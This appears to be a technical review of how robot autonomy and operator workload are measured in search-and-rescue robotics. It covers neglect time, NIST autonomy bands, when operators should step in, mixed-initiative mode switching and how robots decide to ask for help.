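*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) compares three ways of controlling robots. In mazes of moderate complexity, robots controlled with map markers were still performing at about 40% of capacity after 30 seconds alone, while those with the other two controls were at or near zero. Joystick control brought a robot back to its peak within a few seconds, about ten seconds sooner than the alternatives.

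Crandall and colleagues define neglect time as the expected time a robot can be ignored before its performance drops below a threshold. Interaction time is the expected time a person must then spend to bring it back to peak performance. Both depend on the threshold. If a team demands better average performance, the operator has to return sooner, which shortens the robot's neglect time. A neglect time of 40 seconds, for example, means little without the threshold, the task and the surroundings.

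The same method worked with a real robot in a condemned building, where eight students played Tetris as their second task. Map markers again let operators neglect the robot for longer, but intersection commands now produced better peak performance. One reason was that the real robot's position estimate was imprecise, so it sometimes misplaced the markers, a problem that hadn't shown up in the simulation.

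Rescue missions add two problems. First, a robot searching for survivors has no known destination, so an assessor would need another measure of progress, such as new area mapped per minute. That rate falls as unexplored space runs out, however much attention the robot gets. Second, average performance is a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters, since a robot can make excellent progress until it drives off a ledge.

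In *Reduction of User Interaction by Autonomy*, Morfopoulos, McHenry and Matthies of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory recorded every mouse click and drag a user made while operating a small tracked robot outdoors. They did not force users to neglect the robot, because unseen drops and moving cars could have destroyed it. One experienced user took it along an easy course on paved roads and a hard course that included grass, kerbs and two flights of stairs. On each course, the user made two runs by teleoperation and two with more autonomous functions, mainly waypoints.

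### NIST's measures and bands

The NIST framework, which treats human independence as one of three parts of autonomy, goes beyond timing. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume II*, list these measures of human independence:

- how far the robot can decide for itself what to communicate and to whom
- human intervention time as a share of mission time
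- human planning time as a share of mission time, which they describe as the portion of the plan that a person prepares beforehand
- the level of authority at which the operator acts
- the operator's workload

The authority scale runs from assigning the mission, through strategic goals, tactical goals, tasks and routes, down to autopilot settings and direct control of the motors. Scoring authority separately from time is useful because interventions with more authority often take less time. A commander might take 30 seconds to assign a mission that occupies three robots for an hour. The assignment takes less than 1% of that hour but determines what all three robots do. Another operator might spend 40 minutes steering a robot through rubble and decide only which way to turn.

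Huang and colleagues also provide a reference table for converting these measures into an autonomy level from 0 to 10. It has four bands for interaction time, with remote control below them at level 0.

| Share of time a person interacts | Typical division of work |
|---|---|
| Approaching zero | The robot works on its own and negotiates with the appropriate people |
| 6–35% | The person provides strategic goals and the robot keeps people informed |
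| 36–65% | The person approves decisions and provides tactical goals |
| 66–95% | The person makes the decisions and provides waypoints |

The bands combine time and authority, which the list of measures keeps separate, and real robots don't always fit into one band. On the easy course at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the user gave the robot waypoints, which fits the 66–95% band. But the user interacted with it for only 26% of one autonomous run and 30% of the other, which fits the 6–35% band. The framework lets each programme define its own levels from the table, so two programmes could reasonably give this robot different scores. Reporting time and authority separately would avoid this problem.

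The intervention ratio is also defined inconsistently. NIST's glossary limits interventions to unanticipated actions that the task requires, but the framework describes the ratio as the portion of time that operators "are interacting" with the robot. Suppose an operator spends 20 minutes of an hour on planned checks of photos and three minutes freeing stuck robots. The ratio is 38% if it includes all interaction, and 5% if it includes only interventions. A ratio of 38% falls in the band where people approve decisions, while 5% is below the nearest band, which starts at 6%.

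The framework was unfinished when NIST published it. Huang and colleagues still wanted easy-to-use scales, guidance on weighting the measures and a way to tell low workload from high. They considered counting screens or mouse clicks, or measuring the share of time an operator could look away, but chose none of them. By then, ASTM International standards and performance measures for search and rescue robots in a Department of Homeland Security programme had begun to use or refer to the framework's terminology. According to *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume I* (Huang, 2004), the working group later formed the Performance Measures Subcommittee of the Unmanned Systems Committee at SAE, the Society of Automotive Engineers.

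### How denominators change the answer

The Australian field trials show how easily measurements of teleoperation can produce different percentages. Robinson and colleagues first analysed four 60-minute runs in a cave, in which operators teleoperated robots for a total of 8.65 minutes. They then ran twelve 30-minute missions on a test course, six of them with operator control. For those six, they report an average of two minutes and three seconds of teleoperation per mission, which they express as 7.6% of mission time in one place, but they give a teleoperation share of 1.25% in another.

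| Teleoperation figure | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cave runs, as published | 8.65 min ÷ 240 min of missions | 3.6% |
| Test course, as published | Average of 2 min 3 s per mission | 7.6% |
| Test course, recalculated by mission time | 2 min 3 s ÷ 30 min | 6.8% |
| Test course, recalculated by robot time | 12.3 min ÷ 570 robot-minutes | 2.2% |
| Test course, as published in a breakdown of modes | Not given | 1.25% |

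The 3.6% is correct for the cave runs, and it needn't match the later trials, which had shorter missions at a different site. The 7.6% is slightly too high for a 30-minute mission. It would be right if the missions had averaged 27 minutes, perhaps because some time at the start or end didn't count, but 6.8% is safer.

The 1.25% is probably a share of the robots' time, since it appears beside figures of 70% for directed autonomy and 12% for full autonomy, which describe how the robots spent their time. Five of the six missions used three robots and one used four, for a total of 570 robot-minutes. While an operator drives one robot, the others carry on by themselves, so teleoperation takes up a much smaller share of the robots' time than of the operator's. Measuring by robot time lowers the figure from 6.8% to 2.2%, but the published totals don't explain the remaining difference between 2.2%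 and 1.25%.

These differences affect which of NIST's bands applies. Both 7.6% and 6.8% fall in the 6–35% band, while 2.2% and 1.25% fall below it.

The 70% for directed autonomy is the share of time that robots spent on work the operator had influenced. It doesn't measure how long operators spent interacting with the robots, since an operator might need only ten seconds to mark an area that keeps a robot busy for ten minutes.

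A similar problem affects the rate of emergency stops and other safety-related events. Robinson and colleagues report one event per 563 minutes of robot time with operator control and one per 371 minutes without it. At those rates, the two events with operator control and the three without it would imply more than 1,100 robot-minutes in each set of missions, but each set had only 570. The published rates match if both calculations used the robot time from all twelve missions, minus the time robots spent stopped. Using each set's own robot time gives about one event per 280 minutes with operator control and one per 180 without it. The relative difference hardly changes, but events were about twice as frequent as reported.

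A robot's reliance on its user can also be measured by distance, but this can understate the user's work. In the Jet Propulsion Laboratory trials, the robot covered 99% of the easy course autonomously, yet the user was interacting with it for more than a quarter of the run. Although the robot travelled far between commands, the user had to set each new waypoint from its current camera view, which took time without adding much distance.

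Autonomy also appears to reduce interaction more when interaction is measured by time rather than distance. Compared with teleoperation, the autonomous functions reduced the share of time spent interacting by about 71% on the easy course and 40% on the hard one. Measured in seconds of interaction per metre, the reductions were about 64% and 33%. The autonomous runs were slower on average, and the same amount of interaction is a smaller share of a longer run. For a rescue team searching a fixed area, interaction per metre or per room may therefore be more informative than the share of time.

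### What a log of commands leaves out

The user at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory watched the robot's camera feed throughout every run, including the autonomous ones. Morfopoulos and colleagues say the user couldn't do anything else because the robot couldn't detect drops such as kerbs and planters, or tell that a car was moving. The log showed the user interacting with the robot for as little as 26% of a run, but the user wasn't free for the other 74%. The researchers call the need for constant attention "a critical flaw" for any real application.

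Even during teleoperation, the log missed some of the user's work. On the hard course, it showed the user interacting only about 80% of the time, because the user sometimes paused to study the surroundings. Those pauses were part of driving the robot, but they look the same as free time in the log.

A measure of teleoperation time also leaves out the operator's review of what the robots find and any delay before that review. In one of the Australian missions with operator control, a robot detected the mannequin representing a survivor after 43 seconds, but the operator did not review the image until almost 11 minutes into the mission and submitted the report after nearly 14.

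Delays like these can show how busy an operator is. In laboratory experiments, researchers measure spare attention by giving people a second task, such as sums or a video game. Operators on a rescue mission already have a second task, checking the queue of detections. When the Australian operators could not direct the robots, they reviewed a detection an average of 1 minute 8 seconds after it appeared and took another 31 seconds to submit it. When they could direct the robots, the two steps took 1 minute 43 seconds and 1 minute 41 seconds, and they rated the mental demand, time pressure and effort as significantly higher. This suggests that directing the robots took much more attention than two minutes of driving would imply. The evidence is limited, since there were only two operators and the team hadn't asked them to review detections as fast as possible.

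Regaining context is harder to time. An operator who turns to a different robot has to remember or find out what is beside and behind it, what it was trying to do and what it is capable of. Olsen and Goodrich think this effort is probably the main limit on how many robots a person can manage. Crandall and colleagues used the delay between a participant turning to a robot and its performance starting to improve substantially to estimate how long this takes, but warned that the estimate may not always be accurate. In the field, video of the operator's screen can show when they opened a robot's camera view and when they gave the first command. The time between the two includes planning as well as regaining context, but it is still worth recording.

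Eye tracking could account for more of the time when the operator is giving no input. Olsen and Goodrich note that gaze patterns differ between kinds of activity, but that the equipment is hard to use in many places where robots are useful. It also shows only where someone is looking, and a person can stare at a map while thinking about something else or listen for an alarm while looking away. As a practical compromise, Huang and colleagues suggested dividing interaction time into parts such as giving commands, monitoring and collecting sensor data. An observer beside the operator could roughly record these categories without special equipment.

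The intervention ratio's most serious omission is that it doesn't count interventions that were needed but didn't happen. In one Australian mission without operator control, an obstacle left only a narrow gap, and the robots couldn't easily reach the area beyond it. They found seven of the 16 objects, while the paired mission with an operator found 14. The ratio for the mission without operator control was zero because the rules prevented the operator from helping. Without the search results, that zero would look like perfect independence. An operator too exhausted to notice a stuck robot could produce the same score.

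Steinfeld and colleagues describe a test in which experimenters set up events that a robot cannot handle without help, such as an object it cannot recognise, and check whether the operator and robot switch to a suitable mode. If a course contains ten such events and the operator responds to seven, the missed-intervention rate is 30%. In a real disaster, nobody knows how many such events there were, but reviewers can still search the recordings for long stalls, repeated attempts at the same obstacle and detections that nobody opened.

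### A minimum set of figures

An assessment should separate the interactions a mission requires from optional support before totaling them. For example, in a hypothetical 60-minute mission, one operator oversees three robots, for a total of 180 robot-minutes.

| Figure to report | Mission-necessary | Optional support |
|---|---|---|
| Planned interactions: number and total time | 24 checks of detections, 8 min | 2 reviews of search priorities, 2 min |
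| Interventions: number and total time | 2 robots freed, 6 min | 6 waypoints set, 2 min |
| Longest single episode | 4 min | 1 min |
| Highest level of authority used | Approving a report that sends in a rescue crew | Setting search priorities |
| Share of the operator's 60 minutes | 23% | 7% |
| Robot-minutes per intervention | 90 | 30 |

The total time should include the seconds an operator needs to regain context, even if that figure is an estimate. Publishing the start and end times of each episode also helps readers see whether the interventions were clustered and recalculate the figures with a different denominator.

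Some figures can't be classed neatly as necessary or optional. The most important is the time the operator spends watching without giving a command. In this example, the log of commands and reviews would show 18 minutes of work, but if the operator watched the screens for another 30 minutes, the robots took up 48 minutes of the hour. The assessment should also give the operator's average and longest delay in responding to a detection or a problem, and the number of interventions that reviewers think the operator missed.

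An assessment should report these measures alongside how much the robots searched, what they found, what they damaged and how difficult the site was. If it includes neglect time, it should also state the level of performance below which the robot counted as needing help.

Reviewers won't always agree on whether an intervention was necessary. They can reduce disagreement by classifying each recording independently, using a definition of mission failure fixed beforehand. If they still disagree, they should list the case as undetermined and show how counting it either way would change the totals.

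## When and how an operator should step in

An operator should step in when leaving the robot alone would probably cost the mission more than helping it. Helping has costs too, because the operator may make things worse, stops checking detections and needs time to work out what is happening. As an inequality, stepping in pays when

L(alone) > L(after) + A + D

- L(alone) is the expected loss if the operator does nothing.
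- L(after) is the expected loss that remains once the operator has stepped in, including any harm from a bad command.
- A is the cost of the operator's attention, such as photos that nobody checks in the meantime.
- D is the cost of the delay while the operator works out the situation and the command takes effect.

An expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. The table applies the inequality to two imaginary robots, measuring every loss in minutes of one robot's search time.

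| Illustrative costs in minutes | Robot stalled against a rock | Robot about to go down a steep ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if left alone | 80% × 1 + 20% × 5 = 1.8 | 40% × 25 = 10 |
| Expected loss after stepping in | 5% × 10 = 0.5 | 2 |
| Cost of attention | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cost of delay | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total cost of stepping in | 2 | 3 |
| Better choice | Leave it for now | Step in |

A stalled robot has an 80% chance of freeing itself within a minute. If it fails, it loses five minutes before the operator next looks at it. An operator who takes the controls has a 5% chance of making a driving mistake that wastes ten minutes. On these numbers, the operator should leave the robot alone as long as its chance of freeing itself is above 75%.

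The other robot has a 40% chance of never getting back up the ramp, which would waste the 25 minutes left in the mission. Turning it away means giving up whatever it might have found at the bottom, which is worth two minutes of searching. The operator should step in here even though the robot would probably be fine, because stepping in is the better choice whenever the risk of losing the robot exceeds 12%.

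An operator who waits can still help the stalled robot later. If it has tried the same move three times, its chance of getting free may have dropped to 50%, which raises the expected loss to three minutes and makes help worthwhile. But it may be too late to help the other robot once it is on the ramp. Operators should therefore be patient with a robot that is only stuck and act early when a mistake would be permanent.

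Operators don't do this arithmetic during a mission, and the probabilities would be guesses anyway. They also shouldn't use the inequality to trade a person's safety against search time; if a robot is about to hurt someone, the operator should stop it.

### What prompts operators to step in

The two operators in the Australian field trials had each taken part in about 100 earlier runs. In interviews with Robinson and colleagues, they described what made them step in, or would have if the rules had allowed it.

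| Trigger | What the operators described | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled robot | Nearby obstacles slowed robots down, so the operator nudged them clear with the joystick | Speed, or mission success if the robot cannot free itself |
| Repeated coverage | Robots searched small corners of familiar areas while a large part of the course remained unexplored | Speed, or mission success if time is short |
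| Narrow gap | A robot had already tried a tight doorway several times | Mission success, if there is no other way through |
| Steep or rough ground | Gaps between big rocks could trap a robot's foot, but its map was too coarse to show them | Safety |
| High-priority area | The operator realised late in the run that no robot had entered a whole branch of the course | Mission success |
| Area judged complete | Outdoors, robots kept heading for huge open spaces that the operator considered finished | Speed |

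"Safety" in this table mostly means the safety of the robot. One operator kept the other robots out of a dangerous play area after one robot had explored it well enough, which protected the equipment and did little to hinder the search.

Many of the interventions the operators described were meant to save time, and the operators were often unsure whether their help had been needed. One gave a robot "a couple of hints" about where to go but doubted that they were necessary. However, a problem that would only slow a mission at the start can threaten its success near the end. One operator, asked what made him switch to driving by hand, mentioned "panic" and knowing that there were still things to find.

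Operators sometimes step in for reasons unrelated to the robot. One who was in a bad mood after technical trouble felt a stronger urge to intervene, although he wondered whether the course was harder that day. Chiou and colleagues also found that people change a robot's mode partly from habit. The same 16 people drove a simulated robot in two sessions seven months apart, and those who switched often between driving and autonomy in the first session also switched often in the second (a correlation of 0.85). Switching more often was not associated with better performance. *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation* (Chiou, 2017) describes an extreme case in which one person changed mode 37 times in a single trial, taking over briefly whenever he thought the robot was handling something badly, such as a sharp corner.

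A rescue service that reviews its missions could record why each intervention happened as well as how long it took. Many interventions at the same kind of gap would point to a weakness in the robot, while many by the same operator on easy ground would suggest that the operator needs training.

### Operator skill and timing

People with different levels of experience step in at different moments, according to *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-seven people from Monash University and CSIRO, the agency behind the Australian team, each watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. In each tunnel, they could send the robot one waypoint when they thought it was in difficulty. The researchers had recorded the robot's movements beforehand, so everyone saw the same events until they stepped in. The simulation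 then stopped, and the researchers later ran it forward to see how much ground the robot would have covered.

Each tunnel contained a planned failure. In the first, the robot jammed in a narrow passage, and in the second, it got stuck at a dead end. In the third, it took a long passage it had already explored instead of a shorter new one. In the fourth, it struggled with a slope and got stuck near an obstacle. The researchers compared each person's timing with a reference point ten seconds after the robot got stuck at the planned failure.

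| | Novices (11 people) | Intermediate users (11) | Experienced users (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Earliest | Later, closer to the reference point | Later, closer to the reference point |
| Waypoints | Often faced the wrong way | Often faced the wrong way | Consistent, and led the robot away from trouble |
| Ground covered afterwards | Not significantly different from the robot alone | More than the robot alone | The most |
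| Average confidence, out of 10 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 6.8 |

Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped or was close to a wall. More experienced users gave the robot time to recover. One intermediate user had a rule of waiting 10 to 20 seconds, because the robot sometimes solved the problem in that time.

Most people placed their waypoint near the robot, whatever their experience, but experienced users sent the robot in a different direction. In the first tunnel, novices and intermediate users directed it into the narrow passage without realising that it would have trouble there. Novices were still about as confident as experienced users, although only 19 people answered the question about confidence. A service therefore shouldn't rely on new operators to know when their help is poor.

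Human intervention did not always improve the robot's performance. In the third tunnel, the robot covered more ground alone than after people stepped in. It made no serious mistake until close to the end, and only a few participants noticed and corrected that mistake.

The experiment doesn't show that later interventions are better. Experienced users stepped in later and also gave better directions, so either could explain why the robot went on to cover more ground. The rules also penalised early help, because operators had only one waypoint. A novice who used it on a minor delay couldn't help with the real failure, whereas on a real mission they could have stepped in again. The reference point for timing came after the robot was already stuck, which is reasonable for a robot that can be freed but far too late for one that is about to drive off a ledge.

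A more likely explanation is that experienced users knew what the robot could recover from, although they sometimes misjudged it. One admitted that the robot would probably have returned to the most efficient task if the user had been more patient. Operators in the Australian field trials became less inclined to intervene after watching robots complete missions alone, and one suggested that every new operator should start by watching such missions. That would teach new operators when a pause is normal, which is more useful than a general rule to wait.

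Only five participants were experienced users, so their results need particular caution. The statistical analysis also appears to treat the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four. This would make differences between groups look more certain than they are. For ground covered, the overall test for differences between groups only just reached significance, which is hard to reconcile with the very strong differences Jiang and colleagues report between some pairs of groups.

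All but two participants said they would help if the robot asked, and the other two had no preference. Most also wanted the robot to ask instead of leaving them to notice the problem. Jiang and colleagues say this preference was strongest among novices, and recommend that robots prompt novices more and interrupt experts less. But they found no significant effect of experience on the preference, so the recommendation is plausible but not well supported.

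### Five ways to step in

The table lists the ways an operator can help, from the lightest intervention to the heaviest. The times are rough because the field trials recorded only teleoperation and emergency stops in detail.

| Means | What the operator must know | Time it takes | What can go wrong | How control returns to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority region | Which area matters most | Seconds | Robots neglect other useful areas | The robot keeps control throughout, and the operator removes the region when it no longer matters |
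| Assigned task | What needs doing and where | Seconds | A robot leaves a passage unfinished | The robot chooses its next task when it finishes |
| Waypoint | A place the robot can reach and a sensible direction to face | Seconds to a minute | The route leads into the same obstacle | The robot resumes exploring on arrival, if it can find a new task |
| Teleoperation | What is around the robot and what the machine can cope with | Ten seconds to several minutes | The robot crashes or rolls over, or another robot needs help meanwhile | The operator switches autonomy back on |
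| Emergency stop | That the robot is about to cause or suffer harm | A second or two to press | The robot is out of action, perhaps for the rest of the mission | Someone checks and resets the robot |

Lighter interventions require less knowledge of the robot's immediate surroundings. An operator needs to understand the map and the mission to mark an important area, but driving the robot around a rock requires knowing how close its back corner is to the wall, which the camera may not show. With lighter interventions, the robot's own obstacle avoidance also still controls every movement.

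It therefore makes sense to use the lightest means that will solve the problem. A priority region is enough for a robot that is searching the wrong area, but it won't help one whose planner can't find a way through a gap. The operator may have to move up the list as time runs out. In one Australian mission, an operator set a waypoint and the robot was getting there reasonably well by itself, but he decided it was too slow. He took the controller and drove it as fast as he could into a side branch, but there still wasn't time to search the whole section.

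Teleoperation can be much faster than autonomy. The Australian robots needed time to plan, and software limited their speed according to how far they were from their planned path. A person with a good radio link could bypass both constraints. But one operator noted that driving a robot by hand kept him from doing anything else. If one robot needed help with a door and another with a hill, he could help only one. He favoured a robot he could get through an obstacle in about ten seconds and then return to autonomy.

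Operators also need to choose where to give control back. In the Australian run where a robot got through a narrow gap but then generated no new task, the operator said it needed someone to drive it "a bit further beyond the chair" in the gap. If the operator had returned control as soon as the robot was through, it would probably have got stuck again. When returning control, operators should therefore check that the robot has a new task and has begun to move.

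An emergency stop is the quickest intervention for an operator to make, but it can have the longest effect. In the Australian trials, a robot stopped for a safety-related event had to stay stopped for the rest of the run. One that fell into a ditch lost ten and a half minutes of a 30-minute mission. If a problem with the course caused the stop, the robot could continue once staff had fixed it, as when one entered a staging area that should have been closed.

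Some control systems also offer a pause, which gives the operator time to think without cutting the power. With *Hector UI* (2025), an interface for rescue and inspection robots, the operator can pause or stop a mission at any time. The robot can also prompt the operator for a decision, such as whether it has found a victim. But the operator has to halt the mission before changing it or making the robot do something that its current program doesn't support. In a design like this, the robot loses some progress even when the correction is small, so the operator has more reason to leave minor inefficiencies alone.

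*MOSAIC* (2026), a control system for teams of different robots, has three levels of control. At mission level, the operator works with points of interest, and the robots turn these into tasks. At task level, the operator can send a robot to a position, trigger a ready-made movement or show it where to place its arm for a measurement. At the lowest level, the operator drives a robot directly. At some points of interest, the robot pauses its mission and waits for the operator's advice. This prevents a poorly placed measurement, but the robot does no other work until someone answers.

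### When taking over does harm

An operator can break a working robot by taking control of it. In one cave run, Australian operators doubted the robots, took over and rolled them. The operator who recalled that run concluded that operators should trust the system more.

In terms of the inequality, the operators probably overestimated the loss from leaving the robots alone and underestimated the loss from driving them. The loss from driving is easy to underestimate on uneven ground, because someone watching video from a distance can't feel the robot begin to tip. An operator who takes the joystick may also be substituting a guess for the output of a planner that accounts for the slope. We can't tell from the anecdote how often this happens, because nobody counts the times an operator rightly decided not to take over.

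A controlled experiment gives a better idea of the risk when an operator is distracted. In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) had people guide a simulated robot through a maze and back. At some points the participants also had to compare pictures of rotated 3D shapes, and at others the researchers added noise to the robot's laser readings, which made its autonomous navigation worse. The 23 participants with usable data each tried three kinds of control.

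| Type of control | Average time | Average collisions | Workload score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation only | 430 s | 2.43 | 47.8 |
| Autonomy, with destinations chosen by the operator | 484 s | 0.61 | 35.2 |
| Operator switches between the two | 414 s | 0.57 | 41.4 |

With teleoperation alone, people had about four times as many collisions as with an autonomous robot or with the option to switch between the two. Most happened during the shape task, when some participants tried to do the task and drive at once. People who could switch were also the fastest. They could let the robot drive while they were busy and take over when its sensors were unreliable.

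This is good evidence that trained people can choose sensible moments to take over, at least in a familiar maze with two predictable kinds of trouble. It also suggests that an operator who can't give driving their full attention should use a less demanding form of control or leave the robot alone.

The Australian operators gave examples for and against stepping in. One thought he would have done more damage by taking over from the software that steers robots through doorways, although he had done so in his own run when it was wasting time. Another watched a four-legged robot walk into grass on a run where he wasn't allowed to intervene. He would have moved it away, which might have kept it from falling. Neither could know what would have happened, but both already knew how the robot tended to behave in those places.

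### When either side can change the mode

In mixed-initiative control, software as well as the operator can change a robot's mode. It may take over from a distracted operator or give control to a person when the robot is doing badly. Jiang and Arkin, in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, argue that control is truly mixed only if each side is authorised to take it from the other. They distinguish software that reacts directly to a sensor signal from software that compares the benefits and drawbacks of taking over, as an operator would with the inequality. Reacting directly is faster in an emergency, but a good decision in a less obvious case requires information about the task and the operator.

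They also warn that the handover is a weak point. In hospitals, errors in patient handovers have contributed to preventable deaths, and a man in Florida had the wrong leg amputated after a miscommunication. A similar mistake could leave a robot unsteered if the operator thought it was steering itself while it was waiting for the operator's commands.

Chiou and colleagues built a mixed-initiative system that compares the robot's progress with an ideal. A planner calculates how fast the robot could be moving toward its destination on a map without unexpected obstacles. The software subtracts the robot's actual speed to get an error, e, and then smooths it so that a brief hesitation has little effect:

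E(now) = 0.06 × e + 0.94 × E(before)

The first version switched modes whenever the smoothed error passed a limit of 0.07 metres per second. For example, if a robot stops completely, the raw error is at its maximum of 0.1 metres per second, and the smoothed error, starting from zero, passes the limit at the 20th reading. The researchers chose the limit and the amount of smoothing to match when people switched modes in the 2016 experiment.

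In a small pilot, this version switched far too often. The researchers replaced the single limit with overlapping categories of small, medium and large errors. The software now switched only if the error was large and the robot was not reversing, since an operator who is backing up is probably trying to get out of trouble. An alarm, a spoken message and a notice on the screen alerted the operator to each switch.

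The first of two experiments with the system used the simulated maze again, with 16 of the earlier participants. In the second, 12 people used a real robot to search offices in a university building for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that represented living or dead victims.

| Experiment | Who could change the mode | Average time | Mode changes | Workload score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
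| Simulated maze | Operator only | 419 s | 10.4 | 43.6 |
| Simulated maze | Operator or software | 374 s | 13.6 | 33.2 |
| Simulated maze | Software only | 392 s | 3.1 | 28.9 |
| Real building | Nobody (teleoperation only) | 366 s | None | 38.9 |
| Real building | Operator only | 328 s | 9.1 | 25.9 |
| Real building | Operator or software | 350 s | 15.1 | 29.9 |

In the maze, participants were faster and reported less workload when the software could change the mode. One participant said the robot would do something meaningful even if they neglected it completely. But the figures for operator-only control came from the participants' first visit seven months earlier, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The software also made only 1.3 of the 13.6 mode changes on average in the shared condition, and none for four participants.

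The advantage disappeared in the real building. Operator-only switching was clearly faster than teleoperation, but mixed-initiative control was not significantly different from either. Chiou and colleagues blame "conflict for control", in which the operator and the software repeatedly override each other. For example, an operator might drive toward a hazard sign to read it more easily. The software would detect that the robot had left the route to the centre of the room and switch to autonomy, and the operator would take back control. A delay of a couple of seconds after each switch didn't stop the cycle.

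The number of mode changes supports this explanation. Operators changed modes about 11.7 times per run when the software could also switch, compared with 9.1 when only they could, even though the software was supposed to relieve them of the job. The software made about 3.4 further changes per run. Runs also took longer when the software switched more often, although that could partly be because struggling operators triggered it more.

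A later version, described in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022), added a webcam to estimate whether the operator was facing the screen and an algorithm to infer where they were trying to drive the robot. If the operator looked away while driving, the software took over. If they were exploring something of interest, it left them in control. If the robot was already driving itself, the software did not hand control to an operator who wasn't looking.

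In a simulated disaster site, 13 people averaged 0.23 collisions with this version and 1.23 with the older one. Ten had no collisions, compared with five using the older version. The paper gives p = 0.23 for this difference, which would not be significant, but the test statistic implies p = 0.023. Completion times were about the same. The new version also reduced conflicts over control, which suggests that much of the earlier trouble arose because the software lacked information about the operator's intentions.

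Even well-timed changes in autonomy may leave the operator less aware of the situation. *Evaluating variable autonomy for a teleoperated navigation task* (2025) found that people worked more efficiently and with less workload when the robot initiated the changes, but understood the situation better when they initiated the changes themselves. This matters in a rescue, where an operator who has lost track of what is happening may suddenly have to make a decision that the software can't.

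Another approach avoids abrupt changes of control by blending the person's commands with the robot's. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes software that uses the operator's gaze and the movement of a robot arm to estimate which object the operator wants, then adjusts the robot's share of control according to how uncertain the estimate is. Compared with two other blending methods, it cut the time to retrieve an object by at least 61% and human control input by at least 60%. The task was reaching for objects, however, and an operator driving a robot to explore may have no single target for the software to infer.

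On an underground robot, software that can change the mode may be most useful when the operator can't, because the radio link has failed or something has happened to them. Chiou and colleagues list this as an advantage but did not test it. Switching to autonomy is straightforward then, since no one has to approve it. Switching to operator control requires a working link and a person ready to take over, so a robot in difficulty has to get the operator's attention before it hands over control.

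## How a robot decides to ask for help

A help request is an alert in which a robot asks the operator to step in. It lets the operator look away while the robot is doing well, provided the robot asks at the right moments. A robot that asks too late may already have overturned, and one that asks too often takes up the operator attention that help requests are meant to save.

Designers use five main kinds of rule, and each tends to fail in a different way.

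| Method | The robot asks when | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | A simple measure, such as distance moved, stays below a limit | A useful pause sets off an alarm |
| Estimated uncertainty | Its software is unsure about something that affects its next move | The software is confident and wrong |
| Conformal prediction | Several actions remain plausible at a chosen error rate | The error rate doesn't hold in unfamiliar places |
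| Detection of irreversible states | It is in, or close to, a state that it can't get out of | Learning to recognise such states takes many mistakes or many requests |
| Self-assessment | Its predicted chance of completing the task drops | The prediction relies on a faulty model |

### Fixed thresholds

The simplest rule is to call for help when a robot has made no progress for a set time. In tests of *WildOS* (2026), a system for robots that search for objects outdoors, the experimenters stepped in when a robot had gone more than 60 seconds without getting closer to its goal and had stayed within a 10-metre radius. The second condition kept a long detour from counting as a failure. A safety operator then moved the robot about five metres along the branch it had failed to commit to and handed control back.

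Designers can also limit the number of attempts. *Stand Up, NAO!* (2025) describes a humanoid robot that enters a "help me" state after failing to stand up several times in a row, or when it detects a broken joint or motor. A robot with a broken motor usually can't stand, so further attempts would only damage it. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of AI in robots, recommends changing whatever caused a failure before trying again, for example by approaching an object from a new angle. If the cause remains unclear, the robot should stop or ask for help.

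Thresholds are easy to explain and test, but they ignore the reason for a lack of progress. A robot that is planning a difficult route may stand still for just as long as one with a trapped foot. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, worked out what false alarms cost in simulations of robot arms. One of their monitors raised an alarm when an arm had gone too long without moving more than a centimetre between checks. The response was to stop and restart the task, which the researchers priced at ten times a typical successful attempt. Acting on the alarms pays only if the share of successful attempts that they interrupt stays below a break-even rate:

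Break-even rate = (failures ÷ successes) × (share of failures detected × saving per detected failure) ÷ cost of a false alarm

In one of the two main tests, 13.7% of attempts failed and the monitor detected 87.9% of the failures. Stopping a failure early saved about 0.09 of a restart, while a false alarm wasted about 1.24 restarts. The monitor would therefore have broken even if it had interrupted 1% of successful attempts, but it interrupted 7.25%. Over 1,000 attempts, about 121 detected failures would save the equivalent of 11 restarts, while about 63 false alarms would waste 78. Even a detector that spotted every failure immediately would have broken even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.0–3.3%.

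More false alarms than this would probably be acceptable from a rescue robot, because an operator's glance at a camera adds much less overhead than a restart, and a missed failure underground may destroy the robot, whereas every failure in the simulations was a timeout. When the researchers replaced the restart with a scripted recovery, the extra overhead fell by a factor of between 3 and 13, but they still couldn't show that any monitor did better than ignoring the alarms in the main tests. A team therefore needs to know how much overhead answering a request adds before it decides how sensitive the alarm should be.

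### Estimated uncertainty

A robot can also ask for help when its software is uncertain, but much of that uncertainty has no effect on what the robot does next. For example, it may be unable to identify what is in the undergrowth behind it, and asking about that would waste someone's time.

Samineni, Thorpe and colleagues (2026), in *When to Ask for Help*, solve this problem by testing whether an answer would make a difference. Their ground robot gets help from a drone instead of a person, but the same steps could tell a robot whether to ask its operator:

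1. The robot generates 128 possible paths for the next four seconds and scores them by how likely they are to make progress without hitting anything.
2. If the score stays below 0.20 for two seconds, the robot looks for uncertain parts of the map that its paths cross.
3. It scores the same paths again, first as if those parts were clear and then as if they were blocked.
4. If either answer would improve the score enough, it asks the drone to look.

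Suppose the score is 0.15 and there is a dark patch ahead. If the score would rise to 0.60 if the patch turned out to be a shadow, asking for help is worthwhile. If the score would stay at 0.15 either way, something other than the patch is impeding the robot. In 180 simulated trials, the ground robot reached its goal 98.9% of the time, and the drone spent 87.7% less time in the air than when it mapped continuously.

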